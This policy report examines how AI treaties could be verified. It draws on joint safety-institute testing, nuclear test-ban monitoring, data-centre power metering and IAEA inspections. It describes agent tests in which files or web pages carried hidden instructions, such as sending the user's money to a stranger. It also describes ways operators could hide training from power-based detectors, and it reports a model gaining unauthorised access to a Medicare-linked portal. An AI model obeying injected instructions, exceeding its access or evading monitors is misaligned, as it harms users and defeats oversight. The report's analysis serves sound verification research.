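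Human graders were not always consistent either. When asked how a rogue agent might disable copyright protection, a model gave similar replies in English and French. The French grader thought the reply was detailed enough to act on, but the English grader didn't. Still, more than 80% of the mismatches between English and another language came from real differences in what the model had written, rather than from disagreements like this one.

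The scores for the rarer languages should be read with particular caution. One model answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English, so the Telugu score partly measures English replies. Some replies counted as harmless only because they were irrelevant to the question. One person graded all the Telugu replies and another graded all the Farsi ones. Most results come from a single run, though the Japanese and Australian teams reran the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own systems to see how much the computing set-up mattered.

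### Agents

The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents, which are AI systems that plan a task and carry it out with tools such as email or a web browser. The exercise had two strands. The United States was again not listed as a participant.

Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of two models on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as obtaining a fake passport. Others were innocent, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. A third kind was innocent but easy to mishandle, such as posting a list of tweets when one of them contained a password. All the tools were simulated, so the agents could not move real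 money.

The larger model behaved safely in 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, averaging about 46%. The smaller model did so in 14% to 35%, averaging about 23%. English was slightly ahead overall, but only because of the larger model. With 156 tasks and one run, a score of 46% has a margin of error of about 8 points, so most of the differences between languages with adjacent scores could be due to chance.

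Seah and colleagues contrast these results with about 99% in the earlier conversational test. But that was the best result for any subset of that test, and the comparable figure for the agent test is the 60% to 70% that agents reached in a few combinations of model and risk. The averages still fell sharply, from 85% and 74% to 46% and 23%, but the grading rules account for some of the drop. In the conversational test, a model that misunderstood a prompt and wrote something irrelevant could pass. In the agent test, a model that bungled an innocent task could fail, and in English the agents failed to carry out about 30% of the innocent tasks. The institutes also changed the models and the topics between tests, so the results don't show how much less safe a given model becomes when it acts as an agent.

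Automated grading got worse as well. Two AI graders disagreed with people on about 23% and 28% of tasks on average, according to UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*. They were too lenient in most languages. In one task, a user asked an agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and both graders classified the request as benign.

Britain led the cybersecurity strand. British, Australian and EU teams ran two models with published weights, labelled E and F, on two public sets of hacking puzzles in which the agent has to find a hidden string of text. They gave each model ten attempts at every puzzle. Then they changed one setting at a time to see which settings affected the score.

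Most of the changes made little difference. Doubling the text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or pieces of words), produced almost no extra successes. Removing a tool hardly mattered because the agents found another way to run the same commands. The choice of puzzles mattered far more. Model E solved about two-thirds of one set and a tenth of the other.

Results on individual puzzles varied a good deal by chance. Model F succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others on 45 of the 79 puzzles in the easier set. Two institutes that gave it one attempt each on any of these puzzles could get opposite results. Scores were noticeably steadier with five attempts per puzzle than with one, but increasing the number to ten added little.

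The transcripts also revealed faults in the tests. The instructions for one puzzle referred to a file called "encrypt.txt" when the file was actually called "encrypt.py", which alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. A search for error messages found signs of technical trouble in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. The agents could often have worked around these faults, but they generally make a model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it is.

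The full report found that higher temperature settings, which make a model's output more random, hurt Model E but not Model F. The British summary mistakenly swaps the two models; the detailed figures support the full report. This error is harmless in a study of method, but in a compliance report it could implicate the wrong company.

### What the smaller members contributed

Six of the non-frontier members did much of the work in these two exercises.

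| Member | Ten-language test | Agent test |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led the exercise, ran both models in every language and graded Malay | Led the fraud and leakage strand and ran its main tests |
| Japan | Supplied translations of a Japanese safety test and reran the Japanese prompts | Graded Japanese and checked Singapore's English grades |
| Australia | Graded Mandarin and reran the Mandarin prompts | Ran some of the hacking tests and checked Singapore's English grades |
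| Canada | Translated and graded Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu | Translated and graded tasks and analysed hacking transcripts |
| Kenya | Graded Swahili | Wrote ten fraud tasks, graded Swahili and helped to analyse the hacking results |
| South Korea | Graded Korean | Graded Korean, tested the effect of temperature and model size, and checked Singapore's English grades |

South Korea's work on temperature is a good example of what a smaller institute can add. Its team ran one of the agents five times at each of eleven temperatures and found no significant effect on how safely it behaved. In the other strand, however, Model E had become worse at hacking as the temperature rose. The effect of a setting can therefore depend on the model and task, so evaluators have to check it each time.

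Singapore and South Korea later ran their own exercise, which Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) announced in January 2026. They gave three agents 12 routine office jobs, such as helping a new employee get started, and looked for five kinds of mistake with confidential data. Singapore AISI (2026) reports that the two institutes agreed on the agents' main features and then each built its own test environment. None of the agents did every job both correctly and safely, and they often finished a job successfully after opening information they didn't need to see. The separate environments make this a stricter replication than the Network's fraud and leakage tests, most of which Singapore ran for everyone.

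Countries outside the Network can also take part. Participants from 14 Asia-Pacific countries tried to make AI applications leak data in English and regional languages in Singapore's 2026 red-teaming challenge, according to Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

### Points of agreement and open questions

In February 2026 the Network published UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which lists eight principles its members agreed on. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, and choose the model's settings to suit that purpose. They should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, describe each evaluation separately, and put the main findings in language non-specialists can follow. They should also check the quality of their results even when money is short,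 state how uncertain the results are, and consider different languages and cultures.

Hardly anyone would object to these principles, and the exercises had shown what happens when evaluators neglect some of them. The five questions that the members left open are more revealing:

- Should an evaluation start from a theory of how the ability it measures could lead to real harm?
- What should evaluators do first when they can't afford to do everything?
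- Which details should they share, and which could help someone to misuse a model?
- How much should a standard report form vary from one evaluation to another?
- How should they test a complete AI system, with its tools and safeguards, and not just the model inside it?

For verification, the third question is probably the hardest. Another institute can repeat a test of hacking ability only if it has the test, but publishing the test may help attackers, and developers may train their next model on it. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry ministry (ISED), Canada's institute has since argued for as much openness as possible except on such sensitive material. That makes the most dangerous abilities the hardest for outsiders to recheck. Institutes could still exchange such tests privately, but this requires more trust than publishing them does.

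UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the Network met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guidance document. The document sensibly resolves the problem of the pilot's reading test. Under the guidance, evaluators who compare models should always score the answers by the same rules, but they can vary the prompts with the purpose, because a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. They should refine their prompts on one set of questions and report results from a separate set that they haven't looked at. They should also keep full logs and record the exact model version, the provider and all the settings, so that another team can trace a difference in results to its cause.

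NAAIMES suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores, or with other published evaluations, to find out whether the evaluator has received a degraded copy of the model. This check works well with an honest developer but needs care when the developer is under suspicion. If a company understated a dangerous ability and then gave testers a weakened model, its published score and the testers' score would match.

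The guidance applies only to existing automated tests. It excludes agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and the interpretation of results. It therefore does not cover the British institute's most striking test of Claude Mythos Preview, a 32-step simulated network attack. The members say they will address agents next.

### How far a treaty could rely on these methods

The exercises studied testing methods. They did not certify any frontier model as safe or check whether anyone had kept a commitment, and most of the models had public weights and had been released months earlier. An institute that can test Gemma 2 in Malay has a useful skill, but it may still lack access to the next Claude or GPT model before release.

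The teams also wanted to agree. The American, British and Singaporean institutes could explain their maths scores because each let the others read its code and logs. If American and Chinese testers disagreed about an American model, the side with the more convenient result would have little reason to share its files. A treaty would need to establish, before the first dispute, that both sides must hand over their logs.

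Smaller members could help most by replicating tests independently. A second team can catch errors that the first has missed, as happened to Singapore in the pilot, and it doesn't have to come from a powerful country. But it has to be independent in practice. The institutes have shared prompts, software and automated graders, which saves money and makes scores easier to compare, but also means that they can all make the same mistake. The wrong file name in the hacking puzzle, for example, would have misled any institute that used that puzzle, so matching scores from ten institutes would have been hardly better evidence than a score from one.

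Language skills are harder to replace. The American government could hire Swahili speakers, but Kenyan testers are more likely to know which frauds are common in Nairobi, and they could write tests that no developer has seen.

The Network could test fairly cheaply whether its members are ready for verification work. Someone outside the testing teams could take a model with public weights and weaken the safeguards in some copies but not others. Each institute would receive several copies and use its own tests to identify the altered ones, without consulting the other institutes. If the institutes gave different answers, a treaty that relied on their reports would be premature.

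## Monitoring from a state's own territory

A state can put monitoring instruments on its own land without anyone else's permission, whereas a safety institute can test a model only if someone gives it the model. Many countries without nuclear weapons already host instruments that check for nuclear explosions. The CTBTO, an organisation in Vienna, is building the International Monitoring System to verify the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all such explosions. According to the CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System*, the complete system will have 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries, and about 90% of these facilities are already running.

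The stations use four technologies. CTBTO's *Verification regime* explains what each records, and a conference abstract, *CTBT International Monitoring System (IMS) Reaches the Milestone of 300 Certified Facilities*, gives the numbers.

| Technology | Stations | What the instruments record |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 50 primary, 120 auxiliary | Shock waves in the ground |
| Infrasound | 60 | Sound in the air that is too low for people to hear |
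| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound waves in the oceans |
| Radionuclide | 80, of which 40 can also detect noble gases | Radioactive particles and gases |

Sound travels so far under water that eleven stations can cover the oceans. Even so, the CTBTO did not achieve full hydroacoustic coverage until 2026, after it repaired a station in the Indian Ocean, according to its *HA08 North repaired*.

The stations send their data to the International Data Centre in Vienna, which processes it and passes it on to member states, according to a fact sheet by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Member states can also get the raw data. A government that distrusts the analysis from Vienna can ask its own seismologists to redo it, and recordings from neighbouring countries' stations could expose a host state that tampered with its own.

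Australia hosts 21 of the 337 facilities, the third most of any country. The Lowy Institute points out that Australia's facilities cover parts of the Indian Ocean, the Southern Ocean and Antarctica, where few other countries could host a station. Australia's main contribution is therefore its location, which a nuclear power could not easily replace.

### Twenty years of preparation

States without nuclear weapons did much of the scientific work on verifying a complete nuclear test ban long before there was a treaty. A 1969 study by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, envisaged a worldwide network of about 50 to 100 high-quality seismic stations, according to Console in *The GSE Story*. The Americans and the Soviets disagreed about whether anyone could verify such a ban. In 1976, at the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament in Geneva, Sweden formally proposed an expert group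 on monitoring one, according to the conference's records. The conference set up the Group of Scientific Experts on 22 July that year, and the group worked until 1996.

Most of the group's members were seismologists. Members had long mandates and chose their own leaders. Frode Ringdal of NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, was the group's scientific secretary for all twenty years. Sweden offered to host an international data centre, and the Dutch delegation supported the idea. The group ran worldwide trials in 1984, 1991 and 1995 in which countries exchanged real seismic data, so the diplomats who negotiated the treaty in the 1990s could start from a system scientists had already tested.

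Norway's contribution was the seismic array, a set of seismometers spread over a wide area. Waves from a distant explosion reach each seismometer at a slightly different time. Analysts shift the recordings so the signals line up, then add them together. With 25 instruments, the signal becomes 25 times larger, but random noise becomes only about five times larger because much of it cancels out. The signal from a weak test on another continent can then stand out from the noise.

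The non-nuclear states did this with help from the nuclear powers. NORSAR's first large array was a joint project with the United States, which paid for much of it, and the nuclear powers had their own scientists in the expert group. Sweden and Norway's main contribution was to keep the technical work going during years when the superpowers had no intention of signing a ban.

The treaty then nearly failed in August 1996, when India blocked the text at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus. Australia took it to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough, and on 10 September the Assembly adopted it by 158 votes to 3. The vote got around India's veto, but it could not make states ratify the treaty, which takes effect only when 44 named states have done so. Several of them still have not, including the United States and China.

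The treaty is therefore still not in force after thirty years. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the EU again urged the missing states to ratify, and that a lack of money threatened the monitoring. The network operates provisionally anyway, and it detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea declared between 2006 and 2017.

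Those detections also show why the network needs several kinds of instrument. Seismic stations can establish that an explosion took place, but a large enough chemical explosion would look much the same as a nuclear one. Detecting radioactive gas confirms that the explosion was nuclear. About two weeks after the 2006 test, a station at Yellowknife in northern Canada detected traces of radioactive xenon. No station found any after the 2009 test, and a station in Japan did not find any until almost two months after the 2013 test.

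### What a training run shows from outside

The analogy with AI fails for monitoring from abroad. An explosion shakes the ground in other countries whether or not the government responsible cooperates. A training run uses electricity and gives off heat, but neither lets an instrument in Norway detect what a data centre in Texas is computing. Building more stations can't solve this, however well placed the country is.

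A state can gather three kinds of evidence about a data center from its own territory. Satellite images show large buildings, cooling equipment and substations. The size of a substation limits how many chips a site can run. A 100-megawatt connection supports about 100,000 H100s. Heat from the cooling equipment suggests that the site is operating. But none of this shows whether the chips are training a model, and a large cryptocurrency mine can look similar from above.

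Electricity records are better evidence of how heavily a site is used, but the utility holds them and has no reason to show them to a foreign government. Some developers also generate their own power from gas turbines, so part of their consumption never appears in the grid's records.

Customs records of chip shipments give an upper limit on how much new computing power a country could have acquired, provided shippers declare them honestly. In 2025, Singapore charged three men with deceiving server suppliers about where equipment would end up. That July, Malaysia began requiring permits to export or transship high-performance American AI chips. Such records can show that chips arrived in Johor in March, but the chips may have been moved elsewhere by June.

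Together, these sources can often show whether a site is large enough to break a compute cap, but they can rarely show that it did. Detecting an actual breach requires measuring activity inside the site or at its power supply, and the host government is best placed to mandate this.

### Large AI sites outside the frontier states

The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious of these sites. In May 2025, OpenAI, the Emirati company G42 and their partners announced a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. In July 2025, the British company Nscale and the Norwegian company Aker announced a 230-megawatt site near Narvik in northern Norway. Google announced a gigawatt-scale site at Visakhapatnam in India in October 2025. The Malaysian state of Johor, across the water from Singapore, already had several hundred megawatts of data centres by 2025, spread across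 many buildings and owners.

A training run at a cap of 10²⁷ operations takes about 29 million chip-days on H100s. At one kilowatt per chip, that would take 145 days on the 200-megawatt first phase in Abu Dhabi, 29 days on the full gigawatt cluster there, and 126 days at the Narvik site. Newer chips would be faster. These site sizes are announced figures, and companies regularly miss or change such plans. Monitoring depends on the number of chips actually installed and switched on, which a host state can find out by asking.

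Australia has many data centres but apparently little frontier training so far. Almost all of its infrastructure hosts foreign-owned inference, the running of finished models for users (Perth USAsia Centre, *AI in Australia's interests*). That may change, since companies announced more than $100 billion of investment in Australian data-centre capacity between 2023 and 2025 (Lowy Institute, *Australia brings more than a quarry to Pax Silica*), and the government's new Office of AI has the task of "unlocking" AI training in the country (Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, *Office of AI*). But witnesses told a Senate committee in October that Australia should build its own capability and not rely solely on American companies training their models on Australian soil (Hendry 2026, *'Get serious' on sovereign AI, tech leaders urge Canberra*).

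Non-frontier states together host only about a tenth of the capacity of the largest AI supercomputers, and their powers as hosts don't extend to the rest. If they had the same share of all frontier chips, they would still host about 2 million, more than six times as many as a 90-day run at the cap requires.

### What a host state can demand

A state has legal authority over what happens on its territory, including in foreign-owned buildings. It can require data centres to register and install meters, and it can give its officials the right to enter them. Governments already do all three for other purposes, such as tax, fire safety and power grid stability.

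Registration is the easiest measure to introduce. Since 2025 Norway has required data-centre operators to register with its communications authority, and EU rules make all but the smallest data centres report their energy use every year. A register for AI verification would need more, including at least the number and type of chips, their owner, and the main tenants. The tenants matter because the company that runs the building knows how much power each hall draws but often doesn't know what its customers compute. A cloud provider that rents the hall knows which customer has which machines, but only the customer, perhaps a lab in California, knows what the job is. A host state that questions only the building's operator will learn little about what the chips are used for, even if the operator answers honestly.

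A state can make metering a condition of the site's permit or grid connection. Ordinary electricity meters record total consumption over 15 or 30 minutes, which is enough for billing but too coarse for recognising a training run. The extra cost of a faster meter is probably trivial for a site that costs billions. Inspection is more intrusive than metering and needs clearer legal limits, so it is more likely to lead to litigation.

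A host state's authority has gaps. It can order a lab to hand over records stored in California, but may have no practical way to get them if the lab refuses. Some digital trade agreements restrict demands for source code, though measuring power use doesn't require source code. American export licences for chips can restrict who may go near them, so the Emirati government might need US approval before letting a foreign engineer install a sensor in Abu Dhabi.

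A state can also give up its authority over facilities on its territory. Under a 2017 agreement, Estonia keeps backup copies of government data in Luxembourg, in rooms that the Luxembourg authorities may not enter without Estonia's consent. This is harmless for population registers, but if a host gave the same immunity to a frontier lab's training cluster, it would be no better able to check the cluster than a distant country. An agreement on AI should probably forbid such arrangements for large clusters.

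A host state has more leverage over a company once the data center is built. Before construction, the company can take its project to a country with fewer requirements, so a small state that insists on sensors may lose the investment. After construction, the company can still ship its chips elsewhere, but it would have to abandon an expensive building and grid connection. However, a state that waits until then to add conditions may face claims for compensation and will find the next investor more cautious. It would do better to write the conditions into the original permit, and better still if several host states asked for the same ones.

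*Data centres are Australia's chance to shape AI's future*, an article in The Strategist, argues that ambitious data-centre construction would give Australia influence over how AI is governed. This seems true only if Australia uses that influence when it issues the permits, because a government desperate for the investment can host a lot of computing without learning anything about it.

### Australia's new rules

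In July 2026 the Australian government announced that it would legislate standards for large data centres and AI training in early 2027. The Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests* says that data centres will have to underwrite their own new power supply, and that the standards will streamline verification of compliance with energy, water, safety and other requirements. *Nine governments, one rulebook*, an August analysis by the Australian law firm Clayton Utz, says the rules will probably apply to large facilities but not to small ones on a company's own premises. The firm could not tell what the conditions "associated with delivering AI training" would be. International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026) reports that consultations had begun by early October and covered the safety of frontier models as well as power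 and water.

The safety part became more urgent after OpenAI reported that in June one of its models had gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a regulator for frontier AI companies operating in Australia. The companies will have to allow independent evaluation, maintain security controls and report incidents quickly, or face significant penalties, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* reports that they will also have to carry out risk assessments and keep disclosing their safety frameworks.

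None of these announcements mentions measuring how much training a data centre does. But Australia will soon have legal duties for both data centres and developers. If suitable meters work, requiring them would be a modest addition to those duties.

### Telling training from other work by its power use

The Lowy Institute bases its hopes on *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, a September 2026 study by Gargiulo and Kulp. They clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. The probe senses changes in the current from outside the cable, so software on the chip can't falsify its readings, though it could falsify the chip's own reports. They made 930 five-second recordings, taking about 10 million measurements a second. During each recording, the chip was running or training one of 17 open-weight language models, or doing one of 25 things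 unrelated to AI, including sitting idle.

A statistical classifier then sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work. It classified 97% of them correctly on models it had not been trained on, whereas always guessing "training" would have scored 55%. Training is recognizable mostly by the optimizer update, a phase absent from inference, in which the chip adjusts the model's weights at the end of each step. The chip draws less power in this phase than during the calculations before it because moving the weights in and out of memory limits its speed.

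Gargiulo and Kulp also tried to fool their own detector, in another 680 recordings. They split the weight updates into smaller pieces, slowed the chip down, or mixed the training with decoy inference. A detector trained on the other tricks, but not on the one being tested, caught each of these three at least 99% of the time. In a fourth trick, the operator trained only a small add-on to the model and hid the brief updates in a long stream of inference. The detector caught only 48% to 88% of these recordings, depending on the model, but at least 98% after the researchers added a rule that looks for the short dip in power. The four tricks made training 28% to 69% slower. The fourth is a poor way to build a frontier model from scratch, so it is more useful for evading rules on later refinement than for evading a compute cap.

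These results are good, but they come from one chip in a laboratory, while frontier training uses tens or hundreds of thousands. The largest model in the study had 21 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model has. The inference recordings covered only the reading of prompts, not the word-by-word writing of answers, which takes up much of a real service's time. A lab would also have reason to object to a foreign government's probe on its chips, because other researchers have used similar physical signals to recover a model's design and even its weights. The classifier was still 95% accurate when the researchers kept only one measurement in 256, which suggests that a slower and perhaps less revealing instrument would be enough.

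A second study, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), used no examples of cheating to train its detector. It recorded the supply current of an H200 for 23.4 hours and trained the detector only on permitted work, so that it would flag anything else. In a continuous test, the detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden in declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, although a rate based on a single alarm is very uncertain. Inspectors would have to monitor a random sample of chips or combine the signals in some way.

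The method also depends on a reference recording that contains only permitted work. When Kimpson added 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 stretches used to set the alarm threshold, the detector missed all hidden training of one kind. It gave no sign of a fault and still flagged nearly all undisguised training, so an inspector who tested it with an obvious example would have been reassured. A minute and a half of cheating while inspectors set up the detector could therefore defeat it. Baker and colleagues have suggested making the reference recordings on the verifier's own chips, which would prevent this, but nobody yet knows how well such recordings work for other machines.

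### One meter for a whole site

A host state would much rather read one meter at the site's power supply than fit a probe to every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) investigated whether such a meter could detect training. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results, roughly once a second, so the whole site's power use rises and falls with them. This shared signal adds up across the chips, while unrelated fluctuations partly cancel out. Inference has no such steady rhythm because requests arrive at irregular times.

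The rhythm drifts as chips overheat or slow down, so the researchers borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that tracks a signal as its frequency changes. When the operator wasn't hiding anything, the method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second, a much less demanding requirement than the laboratory probe's.

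With a 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute period, an honest site would set off about three false alarms a day, because a day has 288 such periods. To reduce false alarms, the researchers added up evidence over time. Their combined test raised an alarm on only 3 of 2,000 simulated days that had no large training run.

Only one of the eight hiding methods tested worked well: varying the amount of work in each step so much that the rhythm disappears. Its strongest form hid 73% of the five-minute periods. Watching for a whole day caught 87% of the runs, but almost all of the rest would probably have escaped however long the test continued. A small model trained this way needed 93% more computing to perform equally well. If the same held for a frontier model, a secret run that would otherwise take 320,000 chips for 90 days would need about 620,000, so a cheat who avoided the meter would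 become easier to find by counting chips. It is unknown whether the result holds at that scale, because the model in the experiment had only 30 million parameters.

The more basic weakness is that the power data was simulated, and nobody has tested the method on a meter at a working data centre. The method also detects a rhythm in power use that some legitimate work, such as processing a large batch of requests overnight, can share with training. An alarm would therefore justify asking the operator for its records but would not prove a violation, just as a seismometer can detect an explosion but cannot show on its own that it was nuclear.

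Batteries can also hide the signal. A battery that discharges while the chips calculate and recharges while they pause makes the site's consumption look flat. Operators may install one for legitimate reasons, because swings in demand strain the grid. Australia plans to make data centres help stabilise the grid, and such rules could encourage the use of these batteries. The regulator could solve this by requiring a meter between the battery and the chips, but it would have to set that requirement before the site was built.

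These methods also provide little information about the size of a run. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) calculates the maximum hidden computing consistent with a given power reading. Kimpson and colleagues regard total energy as only a weak limit on an operator trying to cheat. As a rough example, suppose that inspectors can account for a site's power use to within 10%. At a 230-megawatt site, the unaccounted-for 10% could power 23,000 H100s, which would take about three and a half years to reach the cap. At a one-gigawatt site, it could power 100,000, which would reach the cap in less than ten months.

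### A pilot in working data centres

The Lowy Institute proposes that the Australian government support voluntary pilots in which data-centre operators install monitoring instruments and give researchers access. Owners of new data centres could include the instruments in their designs. The institute also wants the government to fund a research programme open to universities, start-ups and operators.

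The proposal would address gaps in the research. Kimpson and colleagues want to study real training on many chips next, using an external meter, but say they don't have the equipment. Kimpson works at the University of Melbourne, so Australia already has some of the expertise.

But if a pilot recorded only ordinary operations, months of recordings would show how often the detector raises false alarms and very little about whether it catches training, because Australian data centres mostly run inference for foreign companies. To test detection, the researchers would have to arrange training runs of known size, or persuade a company that is training a model to take part. Volunteers would also have no reason to cheat, so someone should be paid to hide runs at times that the people reading the meter don't know. One team could hide the runs and another try to detect them, with a small prize for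 the winner.

The old seismic group's example suggests also letting foreign experts analyse the same recordings. If only Australians saw the data, others would have to trust Australia's word that a site had done no large training run, and Beijing has reasons not to. Raw power data can reveal how busy a company's service is, so the operators would want limits on who sees it and when. A delay of some months might satisfy them during a pilot, but it would be too long under a real compute cap, since a run at the cap could be over in 90 days.

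## Inspectors with a right of entry

A power meter can raise an alarm about a data centre, but someone then has to go in to find the cause. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna has sent inspectors into nuclear sites since 1962, which is why people keep proposing an "IAEA for AI". Its inspectors check that governments aren't turning material from power stations and laboratories into weapons. In 2025 they made nearly 3,000 field checks across 191 states, verified more than 24,000 seals and kept nearly 1,400 cameras running, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

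### From a declaration to a report

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, every member state without nuclear weapons must accept the IAEA's system of checks, called safeguards, on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The IAEA's glossary (2022) describes the steps in detail.

The state first sends the IAEA a list of its nuclear material and the designs of the plants that handle it, and it keeps both up to date. Inspectors then check the designs against the real buildings.

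The inspectors then check the plant's accounts. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of uranium powder, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg. It should hold 520 kg. If it holds 517 kg, the inspectors have to decide whether someone has taken 3 kg or the scales were slightly off. The gap means little if the typical measuring error is 2 kg, but needs explaining if it is half a kilogram. The method gets weaker as plants get bigger. A plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, and measures it to within 0.1%, could lose 8 kg without any clear sign in its accounts.

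The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" of nuclear material as roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. This is eight kilograms for plutonium, while the amount for uranium depends on enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 from the 0.7% found in nature.

- Plutonium: 8 kg.
- Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more): 25 kg of uranium-235.
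- Uranium below 20%: 75 kg of uranium-235.

The figures allow for the material a bomb-maker would lose in manufacture. The IAEA also estimates how long it would take to turn each material into bomb parts. Plutonium metal would take seven to ten days, pure compounds of highly enriched uranium one to three weeks, and low-enriched uranium three to twelve months. Inspectors need to check more often on materials that can be converted faster.

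Inspectors can't remeasure everything on every visit, so they put seals on containers and cameras in storage halls. A seal shows whether someone has opened the container, though it doesn't keep anyone out. Some seals log each opening electronically. If the seals are intact and the cameras recorded nothing odd, the inspectors can rely on their last measurement. They call this continuity of knowledge.

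Most visits are routine inspections, for which the IAEA gives at least 24 hours' notice at plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week elsewhere. It may make some routine visits unannounced. It can also inspect several plants at once, in case one lends material to another on inspection day. The state may send escorts, as long as they don't delay or impede the inspectors, according to a training presentation from Nuclear Policy 101 (2025). If the IAEA finds the state's explanations unsatisfactory, it can seek a special inspection, which may cover places outside the normal routine, but it must first consult the state. North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993.

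Inspectors also collect dust by wiping surfaces with very clean cloths, and a laboratory examines particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across. Particles from a plant that has enriched uranium to 60% differ from those of a plant that stopped at 5%, and removing every particle is hard. Before entering, the team swipes its own hands and clothes so that the laboratory can tell whether the inspectors brought the particles in.

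The state usually gets the inspection results within 60 days. Once a year, the IAEA's Director General reports on all countries to the 35-country Board of Governors. The Board can find that a state has broken its agreement and refer it to the UN Security Council, but neither the Board nor the inspectors can force entry.

### Who the inspectors are

The IAEA's Director General appoints inspectors from many countries and its Board approves them, but each state decides which of them to admit. Under the IAEA's 1961 rules, a state has 30 days to accept or reject a proposed inspector. It can also withdraw its acceptance at any later time, and the Director General must then propose somebody else. Under the IAEA's model agreement for states without nuclear weapons, only repeated refusals that impede inspections go to the Board.

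A state can do a lot of damage to inspections without breaking these rules. In September 2023, Iran withdrew its consent for several experienced inspectors, about a third of the core group working in the country. The IAEA protested, but Iran had the right to do it. Other qualified inspectors can take their place, but they won't know a plant as well as someone who has visited it for years and notices when a pipe has moved.

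Member states supply much of the system's equipment and training through voluntary support programmes. They host courses for inspectors, design instruments and lend experts. The IAEA has laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, and also sends samples to approved laboratories in member states. A small country with one excellent laboratory can therefore contribute to nuclear verification without supplying inspectors.

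### Iraq: the material that was not on the list

Before 1991, inspectors visited Iraq's main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year. They checked the reactor fuel that Iraq had declared and found it all there. Meanwhile, Iraq was running a secret enrichment programme with thousands of staff, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha.

After the Gulf War the Security Council ordered Iraq to let inspectors go anywhere. In June 1991 a team photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment out of a military base while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. In September Iraqi troops held another team in a Baghdad car park for four days because the inspectors wouldn't hand back documents about the weapons programme.

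Until then, inspectors had mostly checked whether a state's list was correct, but now they also had to find out whether it was complete. In 1992 the Board began asking states to report a new plant when they decided to build it. The deadline had been 180 days before nuclear material went in. In 1997 the Board approved the Additional Protocol, an agreement under which a state also reports on activities such as uranium mining and gives inspectors access to more places. Under the Protocol's text, reproduced in PNNL's *A Retrospective of INFCIRCs 153 and 540*, the IAEA may not use this access "mechanistically or systematically", so it has to choose where to look.

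Checking that a state has declared all its nuclear material is slow. In 2024, 137 states without nuclear weapons had both a full safeguards agreement and the Protocol, according to a table from JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency. The IAEA concluded for 75 of them that all their nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For another 61, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared.

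The UN also changed how it staffed inspections after its experience in Iraq. Its special commission there, which worked alongside the IAEA, relied on staff lent by their governments. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission to spy on Iraq. That December the Security Council replaced it with a body whose inspectors were UN employees. When these inspectors and the IAEA returned to Iraq in late 2002, they found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. None existed, but the United States invaded despite this finding.

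### Iran: what happens when access ends

Iran has had a safeguards agreement since 1974, according to the IAEA's *Agreement Between Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency*. It applied the Additional Protocol from 2016 but stopped in February 2021. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, and inspections stopped altogether. Iran then passed a law that put conditions on cooperation. The IAEA (2025) said that Iran could not suspend the agreement under any circumstances. The IAEA (2025) reported that by November 2025 inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites but not to the bombed ones.

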